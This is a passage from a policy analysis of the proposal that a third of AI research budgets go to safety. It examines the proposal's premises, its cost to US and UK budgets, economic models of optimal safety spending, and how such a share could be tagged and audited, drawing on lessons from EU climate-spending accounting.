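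A week later, scientists from China, the United States, the UK and elsewhere made a similar call in a joint statement, after meeting near Oxford for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The statement appears in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley. Six of the statement's 19 signatories had also written the October paper, so it is not an independent endorsement. In May 2024 the journal *Science* published a revised version of the October paper, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues' *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the joint paper quoted at several points above.

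### Who pays, for what, and a third of what

| | Paper, October 2023 | Oxford statement, October 2023 | *Science* version, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Major tech companies and public funders | Leading AI developers; government agencies | Major tech companies and public funders |
| What the money is for | Safety and ethical use | Developers: AI safety. Governments: academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance | A list of research problems, plus safety and ethical use |
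| A third of what | "Their AI R&D budget" | Developers: their AI research and development. Governments: "at least the same proportion" of an unstated total | "Their AI R&D budget" |
| Comparison with capability funding | "Comparable" | None | "Comparable" |

One third is a minimum in all three. Both versions of the paper apply it to research and development, so the total excludes chip subsidies and finished military aircraft. The closest US figure is the total AI research spending that agencies report to NITRD.

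Some summaries omit that the proposed third applies only to AI research budgets. Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?* reproduces a press release from the publisher of *Science* that describes the proposal as a third of "their budgets". A third of the National Science Foundation's whole budget would be about $2.9bn, while a third of the AI research in its fiscal 2026 request is $172m. A news article quoted in the forum post *The actual statement* made a smaller error, giving the Oxford statement's third as 30 per cent.

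The Oxford statement is vague about the governments' share. "The same proportion" most naturally means a third of all government AI research, but it could mean a third of what a government gives to academic and non-profit researchers. The Chinese text is no clearer. On a literal reading, the salaries of CAISI's testers wouldn't count towards the target, because CAISI is neither academic nor a non-profit.

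The list of areas to fund grew between the two versions of the paper. In 2023 Bengio and colleagues named five: oversight and honesty, robustness, interpretability, the evaluation of risks, and problems that may emerge in future systems. The *Science* version adds "inclusive" development (reducing bias and reflecting the values of many populations), tests of whether a system is aligned, broader risk assessment, and defences against AI-enabled influence operations, biological threats and cyber attacks. The last addition would probably cover most of the spending that met the broad definition in the British package of October 2026, or up to 67% of the total. A minister could therefore claim to have reached twice the researchers' target of one third. However, the package wasn't a research budget, and the claim would rest mostly on biological and cyber defence.

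### What "comparable" means

In both versions, the researchers describe the third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", without saying how close the two sums should be. If the rest of the budget goes to capabilities, safety and ethics receive half as much, which is only loosely comparable. The two sums are equal only if capabilities also receive a third, leaving a third for other work.

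The American research budget comes close to that. In the fiscal 2026 request, the AI crosscut is 35% of the total. If all of it counted as neither safety nor capability, and the safety third came entirely out of core AI, safety would get $941m and capability $893m, which are comparable amounts. But much of the crosscut pays for spreading AI through other sciences, which counts as capability under the middle definition, so the ratio of safety to capability would be nearer 1 to 2.

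The word may also be left over from an earlier, bolder demand. In a tweet of 5 May 2023, quoted by Fortune (2023), Geoffrey Hinton wrote that AI development should continue but that people should "put comparable resources into making sure it's safe". Hemmadi (2023), in *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety*, reported that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had both argued for a ratio as high as one to one. Hinton's tweet supports this fairly well, but Bengio's position is harder to confirm. He may have called for parity elsewhere, but in his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee that July he gave no ratio and asked for major investments "on par with past efforts such as the space program or nuclear technologies" (Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*).

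Hinton has since used other figures. In June 2024 he wanted companies to devote 20 to 30 per cent of their computing resources to studying how AI might escape human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024). He later told CBS News that the right amount was "like a third" of their computing power. Research budgets also cover salaries and laboratories, so a third of computing power is not the same as a third of the budget. The changes suggest that his figures are rough judgements rather than the results of a calculation.

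### The argument, premise by premise

Bengio and colleagues don't set their case out as a formal argument, but applying it to public budgets takes five premises:

1. Safety research lags behind capability research.
2. More money would produce more useful safety research.
3. Companies won't supply enough of it by themselves.
4. Public funders should give safety the same share as companies.
5. That share should be about a third.

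#### Safety lags

The *Science* version supports this premise with the estimate that 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. The national shares calculated above also support it for most governments. There is less evidence about companies. CBS News asked the AI labs how much of their computing power goes to safety research, and none gave a number.

If the serious risks are remote, however, a 2% share might be enough. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, argued in 2023 that current risks did not call for such urgent measures, as VentureBeat noted in its report on the proposal. Bengio and colleagues reply that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. They add that evaluators can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that it lacks one. Bengio told Reuters that AI was progressing "much faster than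 the precautions taken" (Mukherjee, in *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say*).

It is well established that safety gets a small share. Counting papers cannot show whether that share is too small, because the answer depends on how likely and how bad one thinks the harms are.

#### Money would help

Bengio and colleagues argue that simply training bigger models won't solve the problems on their list, and that more research may make progress because few people have worked on many of them. But they also say that some problems may need breakthroughs, and that they "do not know if technical work can fundamentally solve these challenges in time".

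The shortlist for the British Alignment Project suggests that some good projects go unfunded, but funding the whole shortlist would have taken only about £18m more. A third of the American research budget is $930m. At the project's average grant of £450,000, or roughly $600,000, that would pay for about 1,500 grants a year, almost twice the number of applications the project received.

Supporters of the one-third proposal can answer that more money would attract more researchers. Safety's share of papers at the leading machine-learning conferences has risen steeply since 2019, so people do move into the field. Some safety experiments also need a lot of computing power, which a funder can buy faster than it can train scientists. The *Science* version suggests other ways to spend the money, such as prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product if somebody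 develops it. These are good reasons to expect that a large budget could eventually be spent well, but they don't show that this could happen in the first year. A sudden increase would probably pay for many weak or relabelled projects.

#### Companies underprovide it

The Oxford statement calls AI safety a "global public good". Whoever pays for safety research gets only part of the benefit, as with other research. Harm from an unsafe system may also fall mostly on people other than its makers and customers.

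However, companies have a reason to fund some alignment research, such as the human-feedback training that made chatbots useful, because customers don't want AI systems that ignore instructions. Bengio himself wrote that methods for making AI behave as intended "would have tremendous commercial value" (Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*). The premise is stronger for work with no obvious product, such as preparing for failures that researchers have so far seen only in theory or in laboratory experiments.

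Even where the premise is true, it doesn't by itself justify public grants. In the same statement, Bengio argues that companies would have a strong incentive to invest in safety research if regulators made them prove that their systems were safe. In Nobel Prize's interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton suggests that governments can "force the big companies" to spend much more of their resources on safety research. This might increase such research more than government funding could, since a third of the federal AI research budget would equal only about 0.3% of private investment in American AI in 2025. The case for public grants on top of regulation is that somebody independent of the companies has to be able to check their claims.

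#### Public funders should match companies

This premise gets the least attention, and I think it is the weakest of the five apart from the number itself.

Bengio and colleagues ask companies and public funders for the same share without explaining why, although their budgets pay for very different work. A leading AI company spends its research money largely on making general-purpose systems more powerful. More than a quarter of the US government's AI research request for fiscal 2026 was for the National Institutes of Health, where much of the work uses AI to study disease. A scientist who trains a model to read cancer scans should check that it works, but spending a third of the grant on alignment would make little sense.

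One could also argue that the public share should be higher than the companies'. If companies neglect safety because they can't capture the benefits, governments should specialise in it and leave more of the capability work to industry. Matching shares would be right only if these two considerations happened to cancel out. The best defence of matching is political, because governments can more credibly demand that companies reserve a third if they do so themselves.

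#### Why a third?

None of the three texts contains a derivation of the one-third figure. In the 2023 paper, the sentence that proposes it has no citation. In the *Science* version, that sentence cites only *Unsolved problems in ML safety*, a 2021 list of research problems. Bengio and colleagues also published a separate policy supplement to the 2023 paper, but if it contains a calculation, they didn't use it in *Science*. The paper's own research list grew considerably between the two versions while the proposed share stayed at one third, which would be odd if they had reached the figure by adding up what the research would cost.

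The defence of the one-third target is that it can be useful without being exact. If safety gets 2% and the right share is anywhere from 10% to 50%, aiming for a third moves spending in the right direction, and a round fraction is easy to remember and check. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the proposal, called a third "the minimum" for AI labs in her comments to the University of Oxford. This defence works well for the first few increases from 2%, but it offers little guidance on whether a government already at 15% should keep going. Deciding that requires an estimate of what each additional dollar achieves, which economic models are meant to provide.

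### What a third would cost

A third of the $2.8bn requested for American AI research in fiscal 2026 is about $930m a year, more than 90 times CAISI's $10m. The cost to everyone else depends on where the money comes from.

If officials move it from existing grants, total spending stays the same and other AI research loses about a third of its funding. If Congress adds new money, nobody loses a grant, but the bill is higher, because every new dollar for safety also enlarges the total of which safety must be a third. Let T be the present total, S₀ the safety money already in it and x the new money. The target requires

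(S₀ + x) / (T + x) = 1/3, so x = (T − 3S₀) / 2.

With T at $2,822.8m and S₀ at CAISI's $10m, x is about $1,396m, half as much again as moving existing money.

| Research budget | Total | Safety now | Existing money to move | Or new money to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, fiscal 2026 request | $2,823m | $10m | $931m | $1,396m |
| US, fiscal 2025 estimate | $4,191m | $10m | $1,387m | $2,081m |
| UK, generous count of safety | £496m | £104m | £61m | £92m |

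The £120m that the UK has already promised the AI Security Institute would be more than enough to raise safety to a third of the country's research money, provided that the institute spent it within about a year and that all the programmes in the generous count really are safety research. In the United States, even if safety spending for fiscal 2026 is put at the high count of $64m instead of $10m, Congress would still have to add about $1.3bn to reach a third.

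The American request was $1,368m below the estimate for fiscal 2025. If Congress restored the difference and gave all of it to safety, safety's share would be 32.9%, almost exactly the one-third target. Researchers in other fields would no doubt see that as losing their grants to pay for safety, while a budget official who started from the president's request would call it new money.

Moving existing money also requires deciding which agencies, if any, are exempt. If Congress protected the National Institutes of Health but kept the national target, the other agencies would have to give up 45% of their AI research money. A slower method is to apply the one-third share only to new awards. Assuming that expiring grants free a quarter of the budget each year (the true rate varies by agency), about $235m would go to safety in the first year, and reaching the full third would take four years. This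 would leave current projects alone and give the field time to grow, but people who expect very powerful AI within a few years may consider four years too long.

### Rival proposals

Most proposals in Congress concern a sum of money for one body, and the sums are much smaller.

| Proposal | Yearly sum | Share of fiscal 2026 AI research request |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation for CAISI in the House bill | $20m | 0.7% |
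| President's request for CAISI, fiscal 2027 | $27m | 1.0% |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment for CAISI | $100m | 3.5% |
| One third for safety and ethics | $941m | 33% |

The letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies likewise concerned CAISI's budget, not a share of all federal AI research. An advantage of funding one institute is that Congress can ask what the money will buy, as NIST's list of 34 posts shows. This approach also leaves university safety research to the ordinary grant programmes.

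When the *Science* version came out, the University of Oxford compared the American institute's $10m with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7bn budget. A third of federal AI research spending would be about a seventh of the FDA's budget. But the FDA spends much of its money on reviewing products and inspecting factories, so its budget is a better guide to the cost of regulating AI than to the cost of research.

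Another proposal would expand AI research as a whole. In its 2021 final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, recommended doubling non-defence AI research funding every year until it reached $32bn in fiscal 2026. The request for that year, excluding the Department of War and DARPA, was about $2.2bn, or 7% of the commission's goal. If Congress had reached $32bn and given 3% of it to safety, safety would have received $960m, slightly more than it would get from a third of the present budget. An advocate who cares about the amount of safety research might prefer the commission's plan, but someone who fears that capability is outrunning safety would not, because the other $31bn would mostly speed up the technology.

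Recent fixed-share proposals mostly concern companies' computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a 2026 plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that would set minimum shares of computing for customers and for transparent safety research. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning AI systems far more intelligent than people. Because that amount was fixed, it would become a smaller share of the company's computing power as it bought more. Gan asks whether extra computing for safety should come from customers or from capability research, which is similar to asking whether new money or existing grants should pay for safety research.

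No government appears to have adopted the one-third target or any other fixed share for AI safety. The six governments compared earlier all set their safety budgets as sums of money.

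## How much safety spending economic models recommend

Economists ask what the next dollar spent on safety research would achieve, rather than starting from a fixed share such as one third. Any ratio of safety to capability spending follows from the answer.

### Spending until the last dollar breaks even

Let S be safety spending, p(S) the probability of a catastrophe at that level of spending, and L the loss in dollars if the catastrophe happens. More spending lowers p, usually by less with each extra dollar. A government should keep spending until

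−p′(S) × L = v.

Here −p′(S) is how much the next dollar lowers the probability, so the left side is the expected harm that dollar prevents. On the right, v is the benefit the same dollar would bring in its best other use, such as health care. Safety spending should rise if the left side is larger and fall if it is smaller.

Capability spending doesn't appear in this condition, and it matters only if it changes the danger or the value of other uses. Suppose that S million dollars of safety research prevents expected harm worth K√S million dollars, and that v is 1. The next dollar then prevents K/(2√S) of harm, which equals 1 when S = K²/4. If K is 20 and capability spending is $1bn, the best amount for safety is $100m, or 10% of capability spending. Now let capability spending double to $2bn:

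- If the danger stays the same, S = 20²/4 = $100m, which is 5% of capability spending.
- If the preventable harm doubles, S = 40²/4 = $400m, which is 20% of capability spending.

The ratio stays at 10% only if doubling capability spending raises K by about 41%, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

### From the value of a life to a share of GDP

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the same condition to the chance that AI kills everyone. Jones, a Stanford economist, starts with the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10m to prevent one expected death. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10m when they assess safety rules.

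If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He concedes that 4% was not clearly the right amount.

The 5% is what removing the whole risk would be worth, so it is a ceiling. In the full model, money removes only part of the risk. If a country spends a share s of its GDP each year for T years, the remaining risk is

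δ(s) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^(sT).

In this formula, δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable part that spending one full year of GDP would eliminate. The baseline values are δ₀ = 1%, φ = 0.5, ξ = 0.5 and T = 10 years. These are quite pessimistic assumptions about safety work, because spending a year's GDP would only lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

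#### One case by hand

When spending is small, Jones approximates the best share of GDP as

s ≈ φδ₀V − 1/(ξT),

where V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of average consumption. Take a risk of 0.5%, half the baseline, and leave everything else unchanged.

1. A life worth $10m equals about 180 years of average consumption, which is $56,000 a year.
2. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left when the danger arrives in ten years, which cuts 180 to 135. Discounting at about 1% a year reduces it to roughly 120.
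3. Removing all of the removable risk is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.005 × 120 = 0.30, or 30% of a year's GDP.
4. The adjustment for effectiveness is 1/(0.5 × 10) = 0.20.
5. The best share is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, or 10% of GDP a year for ten years.

The exact solution is 8.3%. At the baseline risk of 1%, the approximation gives 0.60 − 0.20 = 40%, which is too large for it to hold. The exact solution there is 15.8%.

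| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5m | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

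Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%. In the model, spending nothing is optimal when ξT × φδ₀V is below 1, which happens when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. The baseline value is 3, so if spending were five times less effective, the value would fall to 0.6 and optimal spending would be zero.

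#### An apparent error in the units

These percentages, from the March 2025 draft, look much too high for the stated risks. In the case above, removing all the removable risk is worth 30% of one year's GDP. Spending 8.3% of GDP for ten years costs 83% of one year's GDP and, by the paper's own figures, removes less than half of that risk, a benefit worth about 13% of one year's GDP.

The model seems to include the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. With a ten-year period, correcting this has the same effect as dividing the assumed risk by ten. The 8.3% then applies to a risk of 5% (not 0.5%), and the 15.8% applies to a risk of 10%. At the stated baseline of 1%, the best amount is zero. Of the cases in the table, only the one that counts a future generation still justifies any spending, at about 5% of GDP.

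Heavy spending can still be justified after the correction, but only by assuming a higher risk or more effective research. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Those estimates, combined with the assumption that the danger will come in about a decade, give spending percentages similar to the original ones. The first few billion dollars of research could also do far more good than the baseline implies.

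Even 1% of American GDP is about $290bn, roughly 100 times the $2.8bn requested for federal AI research in fiscal 2026. If 1% is the right amount, spending that whole research budget on safety would still be far too little. But the 1% includes all spending that reduces the risk, so much of it could be private or go to things other than research.

#### Replies and objections

The 5% figure depends on "the effectiveness of such investment", according to the paper's abstract, and the values for effectiveness are assumptions. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't give the exact right number.

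A larger estimate doesn't account for how well safety spending works. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner compare a future with risky AI to one in which a good outcome is certain but society gives up part of its consumption every year, forever. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10%, even at the very low risk estimates they associate with Yann LeCun, and they call present underinvestment "colossal". However, no one is offering to guarantee a good outcome for that amount, and spending 10% of consumption to remove only a tenth of the risk could cost far more than it is worth.

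*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without examining what incentives it would have to harm or help them. If such a system often had reasons to leave people alone, disaster would be less likely and the best amount of safety spending would be lower. The objection doesn't apply to another danger Jones includes, that someone uses AI to design a deadly virus.

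### Dividing a company's computing power

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies similar reasoning to computing power. In this model, one AI company initially divides its computing among capability research (50%), safety research (5%) and customers (45%). At full speed, its AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top human experts in 18 months, while its computing power doubles every six months. The chance that people permanently lose control of AI along the way is 75%, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. A regulator chooses the split that minimizes this chance, within limits on lost customer service and on delay (12 months at most).

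Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, Z, and the danger at any moment is multiplied by e^(−Z). Each month Z grows by

0.086 × [½ + ½√(s/5%)],

where s is safety's share of computing. At a share of 5% the bracket equals 1, and at 14.8% it equals 1.36, so nearly tripling the share speeds up learning by 36%. The increase is modest because half of the initial learning needs no dedicated computing and the other half has diminishing returns.

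#### When safety research is worth funding

The condition has the same form as the one for public money. At the best split,

remaining danger × knowledge gained from one more unit of safety computing = value of that unit to customers.

One more unit of capability research must also be worth the same amount. Gan also identifies a case in which funding safety research does harm. If the computing used for safety research produces no knowledge, taking it from capability research raises the risk, because the company spends longer at each dangerous level of capability. Taking it from customers would waste the computing but leave the risk unchanged.

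| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed, 5% for safety | 75.0% |
| 14.8% for safety throughout, taken from customers | 57.7% |
| Over a third for safety at first, falling to 5% halfway through, taken from customers | 51.0% |
| Six times the limit on lost services, with capability research also cut | 21.1% |

The policies in the second and third rows reduce service to customers by the same amount. Most of the difference between them comes from timing, because knowledge gained early reduces all later danger. The extra computing for safety should come from customer service if customers could use more than 63.5% of the company's computing once the AI is finished. Otherwise, some should also come from capability research. The 63.5% threshold isn't reliable, because it ranges from 36.5% to 240% depending on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers. Gan describes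 that rate as a choice rather than an estimate.

#### Why the share matters more than the amount

The learning formula uses safety's share of computing, so a company that doubles its computing and keeps the share at 5% learns no faster than before. Gan presents this as a modelling choice. A possible justification is that larger models need larger experiments, so a safety team may need more computing each year to keep learning at the same rate.

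The model assumes that learning depends on safety's share of computing power, so it can't be evidence that a ratio is the right kind of target. Under this assumption, a company that keeps the amount of safety computing constant while everything else grows will learn more and more slowly, and a minimum share is the obvious remedy. The remedy is unnecessary if learning depends on the amount instead. Computing power grows eightfold in 18 months, so a constant amount that begins as 5% of the total ends as about 0.6%, but the safety team would still learn as fast as it did at the start.

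Gan also tests a version in which learning grows with the square root of the amount of safety computing. With a 14.5% safety share, the chance of catastrophe is 35%, compared with 58% in the main version. But the best fixed share hardly changes, because the limit on lost services determines how much computing the regulator can devote to safety.

Even the main version gives little support to a constant ratio. As long as neither use hits a limit, the best ratio of safety computing to customer computing falls by at least 10% a month. The best policy found starts above the one-third share that Bengio and colleagues asked for and ends far below it.

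The assumption is even harder to apply to public budgets. If the National Institutes of Health spends more on using AI to read cancer scans, safety's share of federal AI research spending falls, but safety researchers still learn just as quickly.

#### How productive is the research?

To get the figure of 0.086, Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The 40% is another judgement from the AI Futures Project, and Gan also assumes that it applies to this kind of pause. Gan acknowledges that matching the target doesn't show that the productivity figure is right. Changing that figure greatly changes how much the same safety computing achieves.

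| Productivity of safety research | Risk with 5% for safety | Risk with 14.5% for safety | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the main figure | 97.9% | 96.8% | 1.2 |
| Half | 93.5% | 88.4% | 5.2 |
| Main figure | 75.0% | 58.1% | 17.0 |
| One and a half times | 51.1% | 30.7% | 20.4 |

If productivity is a quarter of what was assumed, nearly tripling safety's share barely reduces the risk. An advocate could respond that such a high remaining risk is a reason to slow down or stop, but this regulator can do so for only 12 months.

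The starting shares are also uncertain. In the model, safety starts with 5 of the 55 points that go to research of either kind, or 9%. Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its research computing went to safety, according to Gan, but that estimate relies on rough labels for a single week.

### When companies race

The single-company model includes rivals only as a deadline. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model several firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down.

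Firms underinvest in safety most when the industry is fragmented. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. They presumably do so because a firm that held back would still face the danger from whichever rival won.

In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on whether the industry is above or below the critical size. A public computing subsidy is an investment in capabilities, but it could make the outcome safer if firms used enough of it for safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that "cautious public entry", in which a public body joins the race and presumably gives more weight to safety, improves welfare in some circumstances.

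Companies may respond to public grants for safety research by doing less of their own. Suppose a firm puts 10 units into safety and 90 into speed, and a government then publishes research that replaces 4 of the 10. If the firm moves those 4 units to speed, total safety work stays at 10 and speed rises to 94. The government's safety ratio would improve, but nobody would be safer. Grants for problems that firms would otherwise ignore are less likely to have this effect.

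A tax could change the firms' incentives directly. Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs and spend the revenue on safety research. This would make faster AI development more expensive, and safety funding would rise automatically with capability spending. A 1% tax on $100bn of chip purchases would raise $1bn, slightly more than a third of the federal AI research request. But according to Gan, the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles find that taxes are not enough when developers disagree about the risk.

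### How much risk a dollar has to remove

None of these models uses a measured value of −p′(S), the reduction in risk from the next dollar, but a break-even calculation shows how large it would have to be. At $10m each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400tn. Spending $941m, a third of the federal AI research request, would pay for itself if it lowered the probability that AI kills them all by about 1 in 3.6 million.

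At Jones's baseline effectiveness, the same money would lower the risk by about 1 in 9 million, which isn't enough to justify the spending. The spending would be worthwhile if the research were two and a half times as effective, or if the underlying risk were 2.5% instead of 1%. Counting the research's benefits to people in other countries would also considerably reduce how much it must lower the risk to be worthwhile.

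Supporters of more safety spending can reasonably say that 1 in 3.6 million is a very low bar for almost $1bn of research on a danger that many experts take seriously. Sceptics can reply that nobody could detect a change that small, and that the same calculation would justify almost any project with a conceivable link to human extinction. Researchers can measure whether a new technique makes a model deceive its users less often in tests, but to convert that result into a change in the probability of catastrophe, they have to judge how the catastrophe would happen. Gan says that testing the computing model would require measuring, among other things, the rate at which particular safety work reduces assessed danger.

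## How a fixed share would be defined, tagged and audited

A government that reserved a third of its AI research budget for safety would need to choose which budget the third applies to, define the work that counts, tag each grant, decide how much credit to give mixed projects, publish the results, have them audited, and decide what happens if it misses the target. Science funders have used such fixed shares, or set-asides, before. The US agencies behind the Human Genome Project reserved 3% to 5% of their yearly project budgets for research on ethical, legal and social questions. The European Union's climate spending target is a better guide to the accounting, because it covers a huge budget in which most programmes have other purposes, and because auditors have examined it closely.

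### The base and the definition

A third of all AI research in the US request for fiscal 2026 is $941m, while a third of core AI is $611m. If the law used core AI as the base, an agency could reduce what it owed by moving programmes from core AI to the AI crosscut. The wider total is harder to manipulate, especially if the budget office fixes the list of programmes before the year begins.

The share should also be measured in obligations instead of appropriations, so that an auditor can look up who received the money and what it is for.

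Auditors can check the most when grants are classified by topic, with expected effect used to decide hard cases. Whoever writes the list of topics shouldn't be responsible for meeting the target, and the list should stay the same for the whole year.

### The EU's three weights

The EU set out to spend at least 20% of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action. The European Commission gave each kind of spending a weight based on how much it expected the money to help. The weight was 100% for a significant contribution, 40% for a moderate one, and 0% for an insignificant one or none. A €10m programme with a weight of 40% therefore counted as €4m of climate spending.

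This method takes little work because officials don't have to measure anything. But the 40% is a convention, so a programme with a small climate component and one with a large component can both be assigned 40%.

In 2021 the Commission reported climate spending of €216bn, or 20.1% of the budget, just enough to meet the target. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022), that total was overstated by at least €72bn, or a third. With more reasonable weights, climate spending was about €144bn, or 13% of the budget. More than 80% of the overstatement came from farming.

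#### What the auditors objected to

Many weights had little evidence behind them. The Commission counted €17.5bn of ordinary payments to farmers as climate spending because the recipients had to follow rules such as those on soil cover. It reasoned that a farmer who broke the rules could lose about 20% of the payment, so it applied a 40% weight to 20% of the money, which counted 8% of all the payments as climate spending. The auditors found that actual penalties were much lower, often only a warning, and judged the climate contribution negligible.

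Similar projects also got different weights. Railways counted at 100% under one infrastructure fund and 40% under others, while electricity lines counted at 100% or 0%. The Commission later recalculated the first fund's climate spending using weights from the next budget period, which raised it from €11bn to €21bn. Without that increase, the reported share of the whole budget would have been about 19.2%, below the target.

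The European Court of Auditors also criticised the Commission for adding planned, committed and spent money together, and for including €1.5bn from national governments in one fund. The method also ignored environmental harm. In a sample of 17 village-renewal projects from a category with a 40% weight, ten were for local roads and only two were linked to climate action. The French government, by contrast, scores spending that harms the environment at −1 in its own budget reports.

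The closest parallel to AI grants is Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time. The auditors examined 24 of its projects and found that nine had a weaker link to climate action than their weights implied, an error of about €0.3bn. Tagging individual projects is more precise than tagging whole programmes, but the tags can still be too generous.

#### The reply, and what changed

The European Commission's official response, *Dépenses climatiques du budget 2014-2020 de l'UE* (2022), rejected the auditors' description of the Commission's reporting as unreliable. The Commission said that any such method gives only a rough estimate and should be judged on whether its assumptions are clear, reasonable and public. It defended revising old figures as better information arrived, and maintained that it had met the 20% target.

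This defence is reasonable for corrections of fact, such as removing the national money, which the Commission agreed to do. It is weaker for the infrastructure fund, where new weights nearly doubled the total after the money had been allocated. A government with an AI safety target could avoid this problem by publishing any recalculated share beside the original and judging itself on the original.

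The Commission agreed to issue common guidelines, to report unspent money, and to base the weights for farm spending on scientific evidence. It refused to track harmful spending, arguing that preventing it was more useful than counting it.

For the 2021–2027 budget, the EU raised the target to 30% and the Commission began to assign weights by expected effect instead of stated intention. In the Commission's example, the old method counted a cycle path only if it was built to fight climate change, not to encourage exercise. The new method gives it the same weight either way, because it replaces some car journeys. The same change would help with AI grants, since applicants couldn't earn credit just by mentioning safety in a proposal's abstract. But the effects of an interpretability project are much harder to predict than those of a cycle path.

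For 2028–2034, the European Commission has proposed a 35% target that covers the environment as well as climate, after acknowledging that the EU lacked a single method for tracking green spending across its programmes. The German Environment Agency's *Climate and environmental targeting of the new EU budget for 2028–2034 overestimated* (2026) repeats the earlier criticism that the weights overstate green spending. It estimates that seven groups of spending categories could fill 38% of the separate target for national plans without any proven benefit. Most of this is income support for farmers. With an assumed budget of €189.5bn and a weight of 40%, it would provide €75.8bn of the €336.65bn required, or 22.5%. The agency had to guess several of the other budgets, so the 38% is only a scenario.

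In October 2026 governments were still negotiating. The draft text still included the 35% share, but the calculation excluded defence and security spending, according to the European Environmental Bureau's *EU long-term budget crunch*, a briefing by campaign groups.

### The Rio markers

The Commission adapted its weights from the Rio markers, labels that the OECD's donor countries have used for foreign aid since 1998. A donor scores a project 2 if climate is its principal objective, meaning the donor wouldn't have funded it otherwise. A project with another main purpose scores 1 if the donor designed or adjusted it partly to help with climate, and all other projects score 0. The OECD created the markers to describe aid, but most rich countries came to use them to report on their financial promises. These countries chose their own percentage discounts for projects that scored 1.

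For *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised* (2017), Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues reread the descriptions of all 5,200 projects that donors had marked in 2012 as helping countries adapt to climate change. One was the redevelopment of a resort on the Pacific island of Niue.

| | Donors' marks | After recoding |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation is the principal objective | 1,393 | 874 |
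| Adaptation is a significant objective | 3,807 | 443 |
| Not explicitly adaptation | – | 3,444 |
| Too little information | – | 439 |
| Money for adaptation | $10.1bn | $2.35bn |

Donors had therefore claimed more than four times as much adaptation aid as the project descriptions supported. The middle score was the least reliable, and the descriptions supported it for only about one in nine of the projects that received it. The researchers coded the projects only once, mostly from short descriptions, and some officials may have known more about their projects. Poor records may therefore explain some of the gap, although the OECD's rules require a project's documents to state the climate objective explicitly.

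Similarly, the Center for Global Development argues that much of a recent rise in aid marked as cutting emissions came from relabelling existing work. It acknowledges that some donors may have adapted their projects to suit climate goals, which could be an improvement even without new projects.

### Five AI grants under the EU's weights

Suppose a government awards five AI grants worth $100m in total and applies the EU's weights to them.

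| Invented grant | Cost ($m) | Weight | Safety credit ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for deception in language models | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Interpretability tools for finding faults in models | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| Robust navigation for delivery robots | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| AI for reading cancer scans | 30 | 0% | 0 |
| Computing centre for AI researchers | 30 | 0% | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **22** |

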